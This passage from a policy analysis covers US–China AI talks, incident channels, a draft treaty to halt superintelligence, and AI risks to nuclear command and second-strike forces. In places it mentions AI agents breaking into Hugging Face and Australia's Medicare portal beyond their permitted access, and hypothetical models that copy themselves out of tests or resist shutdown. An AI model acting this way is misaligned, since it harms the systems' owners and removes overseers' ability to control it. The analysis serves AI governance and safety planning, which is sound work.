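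Dispersal would reduce the temptation to attack. Suppose a developer kept backup copies, spare power equipment and experienced staff at several sites, and this cut a strike's chance of stopping its project from 50 to 25 per cent. Even if the project had an 80 per cent chance of success, the strike would prevent an expected loss of only 20, less than the expected loss of 30 from war. Mazarr recommends making AI development more resilient as an alternative to threats, as do Frelinger and Mueller in their 2026 strategy. Mazarr would combine this with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. These commitments would be easy to break, but either country would gain less by breaking them if the other's projects were resilient.

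The best time to spread a project across more sites is before anyone thinks it is close to superintelligence, since the same construction might later look like preparation for a breakout. More sites also give spies more places to steal the weights from. A developer could limit that risk by spreading out its spare equipment and keeping the weights at only two or three well-guarded sites.

Delaney shows how much the advice depends on whether a government wants MAIM to succeed. Supporters might forgo the strongest laboratory security so that rivals could watch projects and disable them without missiles. That seems unwise, because weak security would also let in thieves who had no interest in stability. Supporters might also build data centres far from cities and military bases. Cautious planners could do the same, since an accident or attack there would kill fewer people and be less likely to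 look like the start of a wider war.

Delaney also identifies measures that make sense whatever a government thinks of MAIM, including research on alignment and on verifying agreements. Governments should add a procedure for investigating unexplained failures. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government could have mistaken the accident for the first step of an American campaign. The two governments could agree now which technical records to exchange after such an intrusion and how long to wait for them before treating it as an attack.

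## Talks and agreements with China

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI under two US presidents, but they have agreed on very little that either side could check. How much more they could agree on depends partly on whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Public evidence suggests that the Chinese government has other priorities for now, although some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build it.

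### What China is pursuing

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for "AI Plus", its policy of spreading AI through the economy. The plan's targets for take-up of AI agents and smart devices are more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and sets no date for AGI or superintelligence. President Xi Jinping had similarly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that April that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

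Other official documents are more ambitious. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, usually translated as "artificial general intelligence". But Chinese officials also use the phrase for general-purpose models such as chatbots, so the Politburo's wording doesn't prove that they want AGI in the stronger sense.

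Company leaders have been clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. These company goals are not a state programme, but Beijing has enough power over its companies to turn them into one quickly.

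China's chip purchases offer some indirect evidence of how soon it expects superintelligence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably buy every good chip it could, so reliance on weaker domestic chips suggests a longer horizon. But low orders don't show how much computing power Chinese companies use, because they can also rent it abroad, a route that Washington restricted only that week (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*).

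Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The public record supports this conclusion, though a secret project would leave little trace there. Analysts could watch for signs that China's approach is changing, such as the state moving chips from many companies to one laboratory, or a sudden rush to buy foreign chips.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, also warns that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Beijing therefore has a stated reason to discuss loss of control with Washington, even if it distrusts American motives.

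### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against US restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

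In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government proposed a way to verify compliance. The statement still has some value because it concerns one decision that both sides understand, and officials in each country can cite it to object if their own armed forces propose automating that decision.

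### The September 2026 agreement

Under Trump, the talks became part of the trade negotiations. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. It calls them the first dialogue of their kind, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva.

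At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. Their accounts agree on the substance but use different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and said both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an "artificial intelligence" dialogue with its next round in November.

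The name "SI" could matter if anyone drafts rules. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent on a dialogue about "SI" and added "superintelligence" in brackets. If "SI" means superintelligence, the agreement would cover only systems that don't exist, so any procedure should define the systems it covers by what they do.

The announcement left out most of the details needed to make the channel work. The White House text names no agency to run it and no type of incident that would require its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,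 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*).

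The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement that Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so it is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

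Bessent also gave two different rules. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone that chooses a single target, while the second might not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd notes, so Chinese officers will probably want an answer too.

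It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but no other outlet is known to have given that date, and there is no confirmed account of the meeting. The Shenzhen summit doesn't seem to have been this exchange, because five days later Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the dialogue as due that month. Until one of the governments publishes an account, planners should assume that the incident channel has no agreed procedures.

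### What an incident channel could do

Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the break-in wasn't deliberate. A phone call alone would not help much, because a deliberate attacker could make the same call.

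Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect an innocent United States to call them 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one to call 60 per cent of the time, as a cover story. A call alone would then reduce the chance of a deliberate attack only to about 22 per cent. If the Americans also sent the agents' records and a working command for stopping the agents, which a guilty government might do only 10 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

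Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that the trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. However, Triolo's threshold might also produce many warnings, judging by how many organisations OpenAI has had to notify.

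The two governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine notices of unauthorised access within a day and reserving urgent calls for events that endanger lives or essential services. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have both leaders told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

Triolo thinks both countries first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. California law normally gives developers 15 days to report, so Beijing could wait more than two weeks for a warning even if the hotline took only a minute. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, likewise argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should settle what they must report, how quickly, what they must share, and what happens if one doesn't comply.

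An AI emergency channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts are among the first things Beijing suspends in a dispute, so it may be safer to have technical agencies run the AI channel and test it every month. The White House would need to connect Bessent's dialogue with the Pentagon's planned system for incident reports from companies.

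### Shared findings and warnings of dangerous results

Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Abiri proposes that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This is a promising subject because each government could impose the requirements on its own companies without inspecting the other country's. The two governments could start with tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown order, which reveal much less about weapons than tests of hacking skill.

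The exchange would be unequal. Many leading Chinese companies publish their model weights, so American testers can examine those models without needing permission, but Chinese testers can use the leading American models only as customers do, with the safety filters on. Beijing may therefore ask for more access than Washington wants to give, and Washington could offer summaries of safety tests instead.

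A warning about a dangerous test result would come earlier than an incident report, after a model did something alarming but before it harmed anyone. As a rough precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI could cover a model that copied itself out of a test environment or prevented its operators from shutting it down.

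The recipient might suspect a trick, so the sender could invite foreign scientists to watch the model misbehave on an isolated computer, without letting them see its weights or training methods. The sender should reveal as little as possible about how soon the model will be ready, because a rival that thinks it is behind may rush.

### Unofficial meetings

Scientists and former officials can discuss proposals that governments are not ready to make. In March 2024, leading Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement was not binding, but it gave the two governments a draft that neither had to present as its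 own.

Such meetings have limits. The Chinese participants may need official permission and may report to their government, and the Americans may have no influence on Trump. Attendees are also more likely than most officials to think that AI is dangerous. Still, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each side sees the risks is the easiest thing to achieve soon.

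Yuyuan Tantian cites California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could build trust with China ahead of Washington. The state could compare its reporting rules with China's, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and California does not control the federal agencies that would handle a serious incident.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. MIRI researchers have drafted one anyway, so that governments would have something to use if they changed their minds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using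 existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, which could later admit other states.

The agreement would set limits on the total number of calculations in a training run. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take, assuming each performs 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second.

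| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 calculations | No approval needed | Up to two weeks |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than four years |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a training run. DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025 used about four times as much computing as the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous system.

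To verify an agreement, police and intelligence agencies would first find the chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. Tracking new chips would be easier because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then stay in the monitored data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might do some of this checking, which would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. Each superpower could also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, without depending on an international body.

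Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to report secret work.

After a violation, members could restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and refuse visas. If these measures failed, members could disrupt the violator's project, which might work against a small state. If the violator were China or the United States, the other would have to decide whether to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's project, as in MAIM, though it would probably have more time to decide.

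### Where the draft agreement could fail

Hidden chips are an obvious danger. At the assumed speed, one permitted group of 16 chips would take four years to reach the upper limit. A government that secretly linked 100 such groups, or 1,600 chips costing about $50 million, could reach it in about two weeks. Linking distant chips is slower and harder, but a state could put all 1,600 in one ordinary-looking building. Verifiers would have to find almost all the world's advanced chips, including those already smuggled.

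If research kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, then after 16 months a run at the upper limit could match one four times as large today. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part to verify, because counting chips in a hall won't show inspectors whether a mathematician is working on a forbidden idea at home. The ban would also have to define clearly what it forbids, or governments could use it to silence scientists they disliked.

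Training is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers. Much of that work looks like answering customers' questions, so inspectors might need detailed access to software that companies want to keep secret.

A party could also leave the agreement openly. The monitored chips would still be in its territory, so it could expel the inspectors and restart training within weeks. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later. If one superpower left an AI agreement, the other could restart training too, so leaving would not guarantee a long lead, but the race would resume with both sides alarmed.

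The draft agreement needs wide participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They concede that the agreement would also give up useful AI and the US lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thought the chance was 0.1 per cent, or who expected the halt to fail after three years, could reasonably reject the agreement.

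They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Trump opposes rules that would stifle the technology, and Bessent said in the same interview as his Shenzhen announcement that the United States "must stay ahead". Governments could still begin the slowest parts of the work, such as testing ways to verify how chips are used in their own data centres, which would help enforce export controls even if nobody signed the agreement.

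### The risks of talking

Talks could leak knowledge of how to build more capable AI. An American expert who explains a hacking test may teach Chinese engineers how to build a better hacking model, and an inspector may learn how a company trains its systems. Triolo thinks how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Officials can reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand on a short list of what negotiators may share. For an incident, the list could include records of what an agent did on the victim's computers, many of which the victim already has.

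A government may also use talks to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said after Shenzhen that Beijing had achieved its goal, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). China has a motive to do so, since it wants to stop new US chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, says China needs to halt the "spiral" of restrictions.

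But a government gains time from talks only if the other side suspends something while they last, and Washington has not. A new rule restricting Chinese access to chips appeared on the day the leaders met. A government can protect itself by refusing to suspend other measures just to keep a meeting scheduled, but continuing the restrictions draws objections from China. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accuses Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation while it restricts exports. Foreign minister Wang Yi has made a similar complaint about treating too many subjects as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). If China links AI talks to export controls, it could suspend the incident channel in a dispute about chips. The two governments should agree in advance to keep the channel open when they suspend other talks.

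American warnings about superintelligence could convince Chinese leaders that they have to build it first. Negotiators therefore have good reason to choose their words carefully, but the risk is a weak reason to say nothing, since Chinese official documents already discuss AI that escapes human control. American negotiators would probably do less harm by describing how their own systems had failed, because a failure gives a rival less reason to want the technology.

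False reassurance may be the most serious of these dangers, because a vague promise can satisfy the public and leave the armed forces unchanged. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded a huge secret programme to make such weapons after signing it. Planners should therefore give an unverified Chinese promise almost no weight when they decide which defences to build. A promise can still be useful if it leads to clearer rules. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Experts from both countries could write such scenarios together, which would force them to decide what "human control" means in each scenario.

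### Contact that works without trust

Contact doesn't require trust when the recipient can check the information for itself, or when neither side gives up anything it would miss if the other cheated.

| Form of contact | Does it work without trust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings with technical records | Yes | The victim can compare the records with its own |
| Published safety research and test methods | Yes | Anyone can repeat the work |
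| Unofficial expert meetings | Yes | Nobody makes a binding commitment |
| Warnings of dangerous test results | Partly | The recipient may need to see a demonstration |
| Limits on the size of training runs | Only with inspections | Hidden chips could give a cheat the lead |
| Human control of military AI | No | Outsiders can't see how a command system makes decisions |
| Bans on research | Hardly | Ideas leave little physical evidence |

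Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If so, the two governments would do better to spend the next few months making the incident channel work than seeking a larger agreement. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could each name an agency to staff the channel around the clock, approve a one-page form for the first message, and have their duty officers send a practice warning before the end of January.

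## Russia, other nuclear states and allies

Russia has no AI company near the frontier, and sanctions make it hard for Russian firms to buy advanced chips. But it has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, and its intelligence services have repeatedly broken into American networks. In 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had tampered with updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, to get into several US government departments. Spies with those skills might be able to steal or sabotage an AI model that Russian engineers couldn't build.

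Russian leaders also have particular reason to fear an American breakthrough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If the United States built a superintelligence first, China might follow within months, but Russia would have to rely on theft, Chinese help or its nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so the two governments have fewer ways to reassure each other.

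### Official statements and state-media commentary

Russia's foreign ministry objected on 12 October 2026 to the US relabelling of AI as "super intelligence". Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said the change departed from the principle that humans should keep control of significant decisions and fitted an American strategy of technological dominance, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Prime's fuller Russian-language report, *Москва озабочена переименованием США понятия "суперинтеллект"* (2026), also lists his priorities for Russia, which include access to technology without discrimination, open-source models and resistance to "technological colonialism". These are mostly complaints about sanctions and market power, and they don't suggest that Moscow thinks an American superintelligence is close.

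Translation could cause more alarm than the policy itself. English distinguishes "super intelligence" from "superintelligence" only by a space, while the Russian reports write the term as one word. Prime also described Trump's term as a name for a new stage in AI's development, but his order applies it to all AI, including old software. A Russian reader could conclude that Washington had announced a technical advance.

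There is little public evidence of an official Russian view of the Super Intelligence Force. The Force is a group of officials who can only make recommendations, but an opinion column on the state-owned website Ukraina.ru, *США запустили "силы суперинтеллекта"*, claims that Trump has in effect created a new branch of the armed forces. The Russian version of the Force's name uses *sily*, the word for armed forces, which may have encouraged the mistake. The column also describes a hypothetical superintelligence on an American aircraft carrier controlling a crewless tank in Ukraine, and it urges Russia to build an equivalent. It is one writer's opinion, so foreign analysts shouldn't treat it as evidence of a Russian programme. Other state media were calmer, and Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) mostly repeated the American press release.

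Russia's UN resolution is better evidence of its policy, because its diplomats drafted it and argued for it. The resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few states and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. A committee of the General Assembly approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while the Russian reports give 42. The result suggests that the complaint about unequal access appeals to many countries besides Russia's usual partners.

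### Could AI remove a second-strike capability?

Russia's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, depends heavily on submarines and road-mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that advanced AI could find both, or make missile defence almost perfect. AI might, for example, combine ocean sounds, satellite images and radio signals faster than human analysts could. It might also break into the networks that carry launch orders.

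In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat these methods. A disarming strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned on the first attempt, and nobody could test it beforehand. The target could add decoys and move its launchers at random. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put them in large lakes, such as Baikal and Superior.

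Fearon would protect launch orders by isolating more of the command system from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. An AI that got through might block those orders only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Missile defences would have to deal with decoys and warheads that change course unpredictably. A state could also bypass missile defences by smuggling bombs into the enemy's country or sending them underwater.

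Fearon treats a disarming strike and a perfect defence as separate problems. An attacker could combine them, and then neither would have to be perfect. Suppose Russia has 100 mobile launchers with four warheads each, and each of the attacker's attempts succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each launcher and of stopping each warhead that gets away | Chance that the strike alone destroys every launcher | Chance that no warhead gets through the strike and the defence |
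|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 39% |
| 99% | 37% | 96% |

The real odds would be much worse for the attacker, because Russia also has submarines, silos and bombers. A president would have no way to check the estimates, and a mistake could destroy American cities. But the combination helps explain why Russian planners worry about missile defences that could never stop a full-scale attack. Trump's plan for a national missile shield, Golden Dome, gives them another reason to worry.

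Fearon's argument also depends on having time to respond. A new submarine takes years to build, whereas an intelligence explosion might produce better detection methods in months. Russia's quickest response would be to move its existing launchers out of their garrisons and put more submarines to sea.

Countries with smaller nuclear forces may be more exposed. Britain's own nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and it guarantees only that at least one submarine is always on patrol. A breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore threaten Britain more than Russia, even if an ally made the breakthrough and a spy later stole it. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on weapons that can survive an attack.

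### Why the fear is dangerous even if it is wrong

Fearon doubts that better odds would persuade a leader to plan a first strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger".

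Suppose Russian intelligence wrongly reports that an American model can track submarines. During a crisis in the Baltic, Moscow sends its mobile launchers into the forests as a precaution. American satellites detect the movement, and because Russia would also move its launchers this way before an attack, Washington raises its alert level. Russian officials take the American alert as confirmation of the original report.

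Soviet intelligence once helped create a similar fear. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN, ordering officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said his colleagues sent in alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, even though they didn't believe them. Officers ordered to find an American superintelligence today could fill their reports with Pentagon documents that use the words "super intelligence".

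Fear can also lead states to build new weapons. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence, and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, appear to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo. He accepts that countermeasures against AI could bring new dangers as well as costs. For instance, bombs hidden in a rival's ports would be much harder to control than missiles in silos.

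### AI in nuclear command

A state that feared losing contact with its forces might automate part of its response. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. That system, Perimeter, went on duty in 1985. According to most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles.

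Perimeter's designers considered a version without the officers but rejected it, so the system is only a partial precedent for letting a machine decide. It may have made war less likely in one respect, because leaders who expect retaliation after their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service. If Moscow came to believe that AI could also disable the bunker, it might reconsider the fully automatic version.

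A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. Foreign governments therefore can't safely assume that killing or isolating North Korea's leader would prevent retaliation, although the law doesn't prove that the country has a machine that can launch missiles automatically.

AI could also distort decisions that people still make. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that developers have little data for training or testing a model for nuclear command. An enemy could corrupt that data, and operators under pressure might trust the model too much. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many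 more. An operator who trusted the system because it was nearly always right might not have questioned the warning.

Britain, France and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons use, and China and the United States made a similar statement in 2024. India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia isn't known to have made a comparable pledge. Alimov didn't mention nuclear weapons in his remark about human control of significant decisions.

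Outsiders have few ways to check any of these promises. A survey by Lora Saalman of the Swedish institute SIPRI found that China and India have released little official information about their nuclear command systems, while the United States has historically published a great deal (summarised in European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks, 2026).

### How the nuclear states voted

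The UN General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command for the first time in 2025. A state's vote is not a reliable guide to whether it favours human control.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, full Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
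| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The figures and names come from two UN records, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained on the nuclear resolution.

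That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying so. It isn't legally binding. According to RSIS, Britain, France and the United States objected that it ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia said nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Voting against the text showed how reluctant these governments are to let others write rules for their arsenals, but it didn't imply support for letting machines launch missiles.

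The United States supported the 2024 UN resolution on the broader question of military AI but opposed the 2025 one, which it said risked leading to "a global governance regime", according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). American and Russian opposition also weakened the outcome of talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the participants left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

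At a UN conference in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

A nuclear-armed state could add specific commitments to its promise without accepting inspections. It could publish how many people must approve a launch and rule out any system that sends the launch order by itself. It could also require two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to confirm an attack, without counting an AI's interpretation of the data as either one.

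### The Security Council and a two-power arrangement

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, September 2026). At the Council's session that month, the United States rejected global governance of AI. China called for restrictions and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly, according to CNews. Two days after the briefing, Washington and Beijing announced their own dialogue and incident channel.

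The UN Security Council is unlikely to regulate superintelligence, since the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a binding decision, but it is one of the few places where all five meet regularly. A warning delivered there about an uncontrolled AI would reach Russia and China at the same time, so each would have less reason to suspect a private deal.

Whether a US–China arrangement could last without Russia depends on its terms. A channel for discussing incidents could work between two states, but Russia could exploit it. In 2018 Russian military hackers attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software designed to look like North Korean work. A similar operation against a Chinese AI laboratory could lead Beijing to blame Washington, and American denials over the channel might not persuade Chinese officials. The two sides would need to compare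 technical evidence before either retaliated.

If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Russian early-warning network, the US–China channel would not help. But the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents already requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other of signs of interference with missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. They could send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers they set up in the late 1980s. Officials could agree on a standard form for reporting incidents involving AI without negotiating a new treaty.

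Limits on training could work without Russia for a while, because Russia has too few advanced chips to overtake the United States and China quickly. It might still shelter a foreign developer or a hidden data centre, so the two larger powers would eventually need its cooperation or need to monitor its chip imports closely. Russia would have good reason to accept a halt, because it is so far behind that it has the most to lose from a race.

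Russia would probably object much more strongly to an arrangement that let only the United States and China build superintelligence. It already opposes that kind of concentration in its UN resolution, and its leaders might fear permanent subordination. They could respond with theft, sabotage or nuclear threats. An American offer to China would therefore be safer if it came with a promise to Russia that neither country would use advanced AI against Russian nuclear forces. Moscow couldn't fully verify this promise, but Washington could support it by explaining the purpose of its missile-defence and submarine-tracking programmes.

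### What allies and middle powers can do

Allies can begin by sharing warnings. Australia learned of the Medicare breach nearly three months late, and other governments may discover similar incidents before Washington does. An agreement could require each country to tell the others within 24 hours when an AI system breaks into a public network. Governments could use the same contacts to share test results before a model's release, if the developer allows it.

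Several allies also control parts of the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. These governments can protect factories from spies and saboteurs, check whether resellers pass chips to Russia, and keep spare parts for machines that take months to replace. They also have influence over Washington, because American export controls work poorly without their cooperation.

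Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, proposes using that kind of influence to enforce safety and security standards for AI. A coalition could impose tariffs, financial restrictions or visa bans on states that broke the standards, and offer early access to AI's commercial benefits to states that complied. The penalties would work better against a country that wants trade than against Russia, which already faces heavy sanctions. The offer of access might influence Russia more, and it would also address some of the complaints behind Russia's UN resolution.

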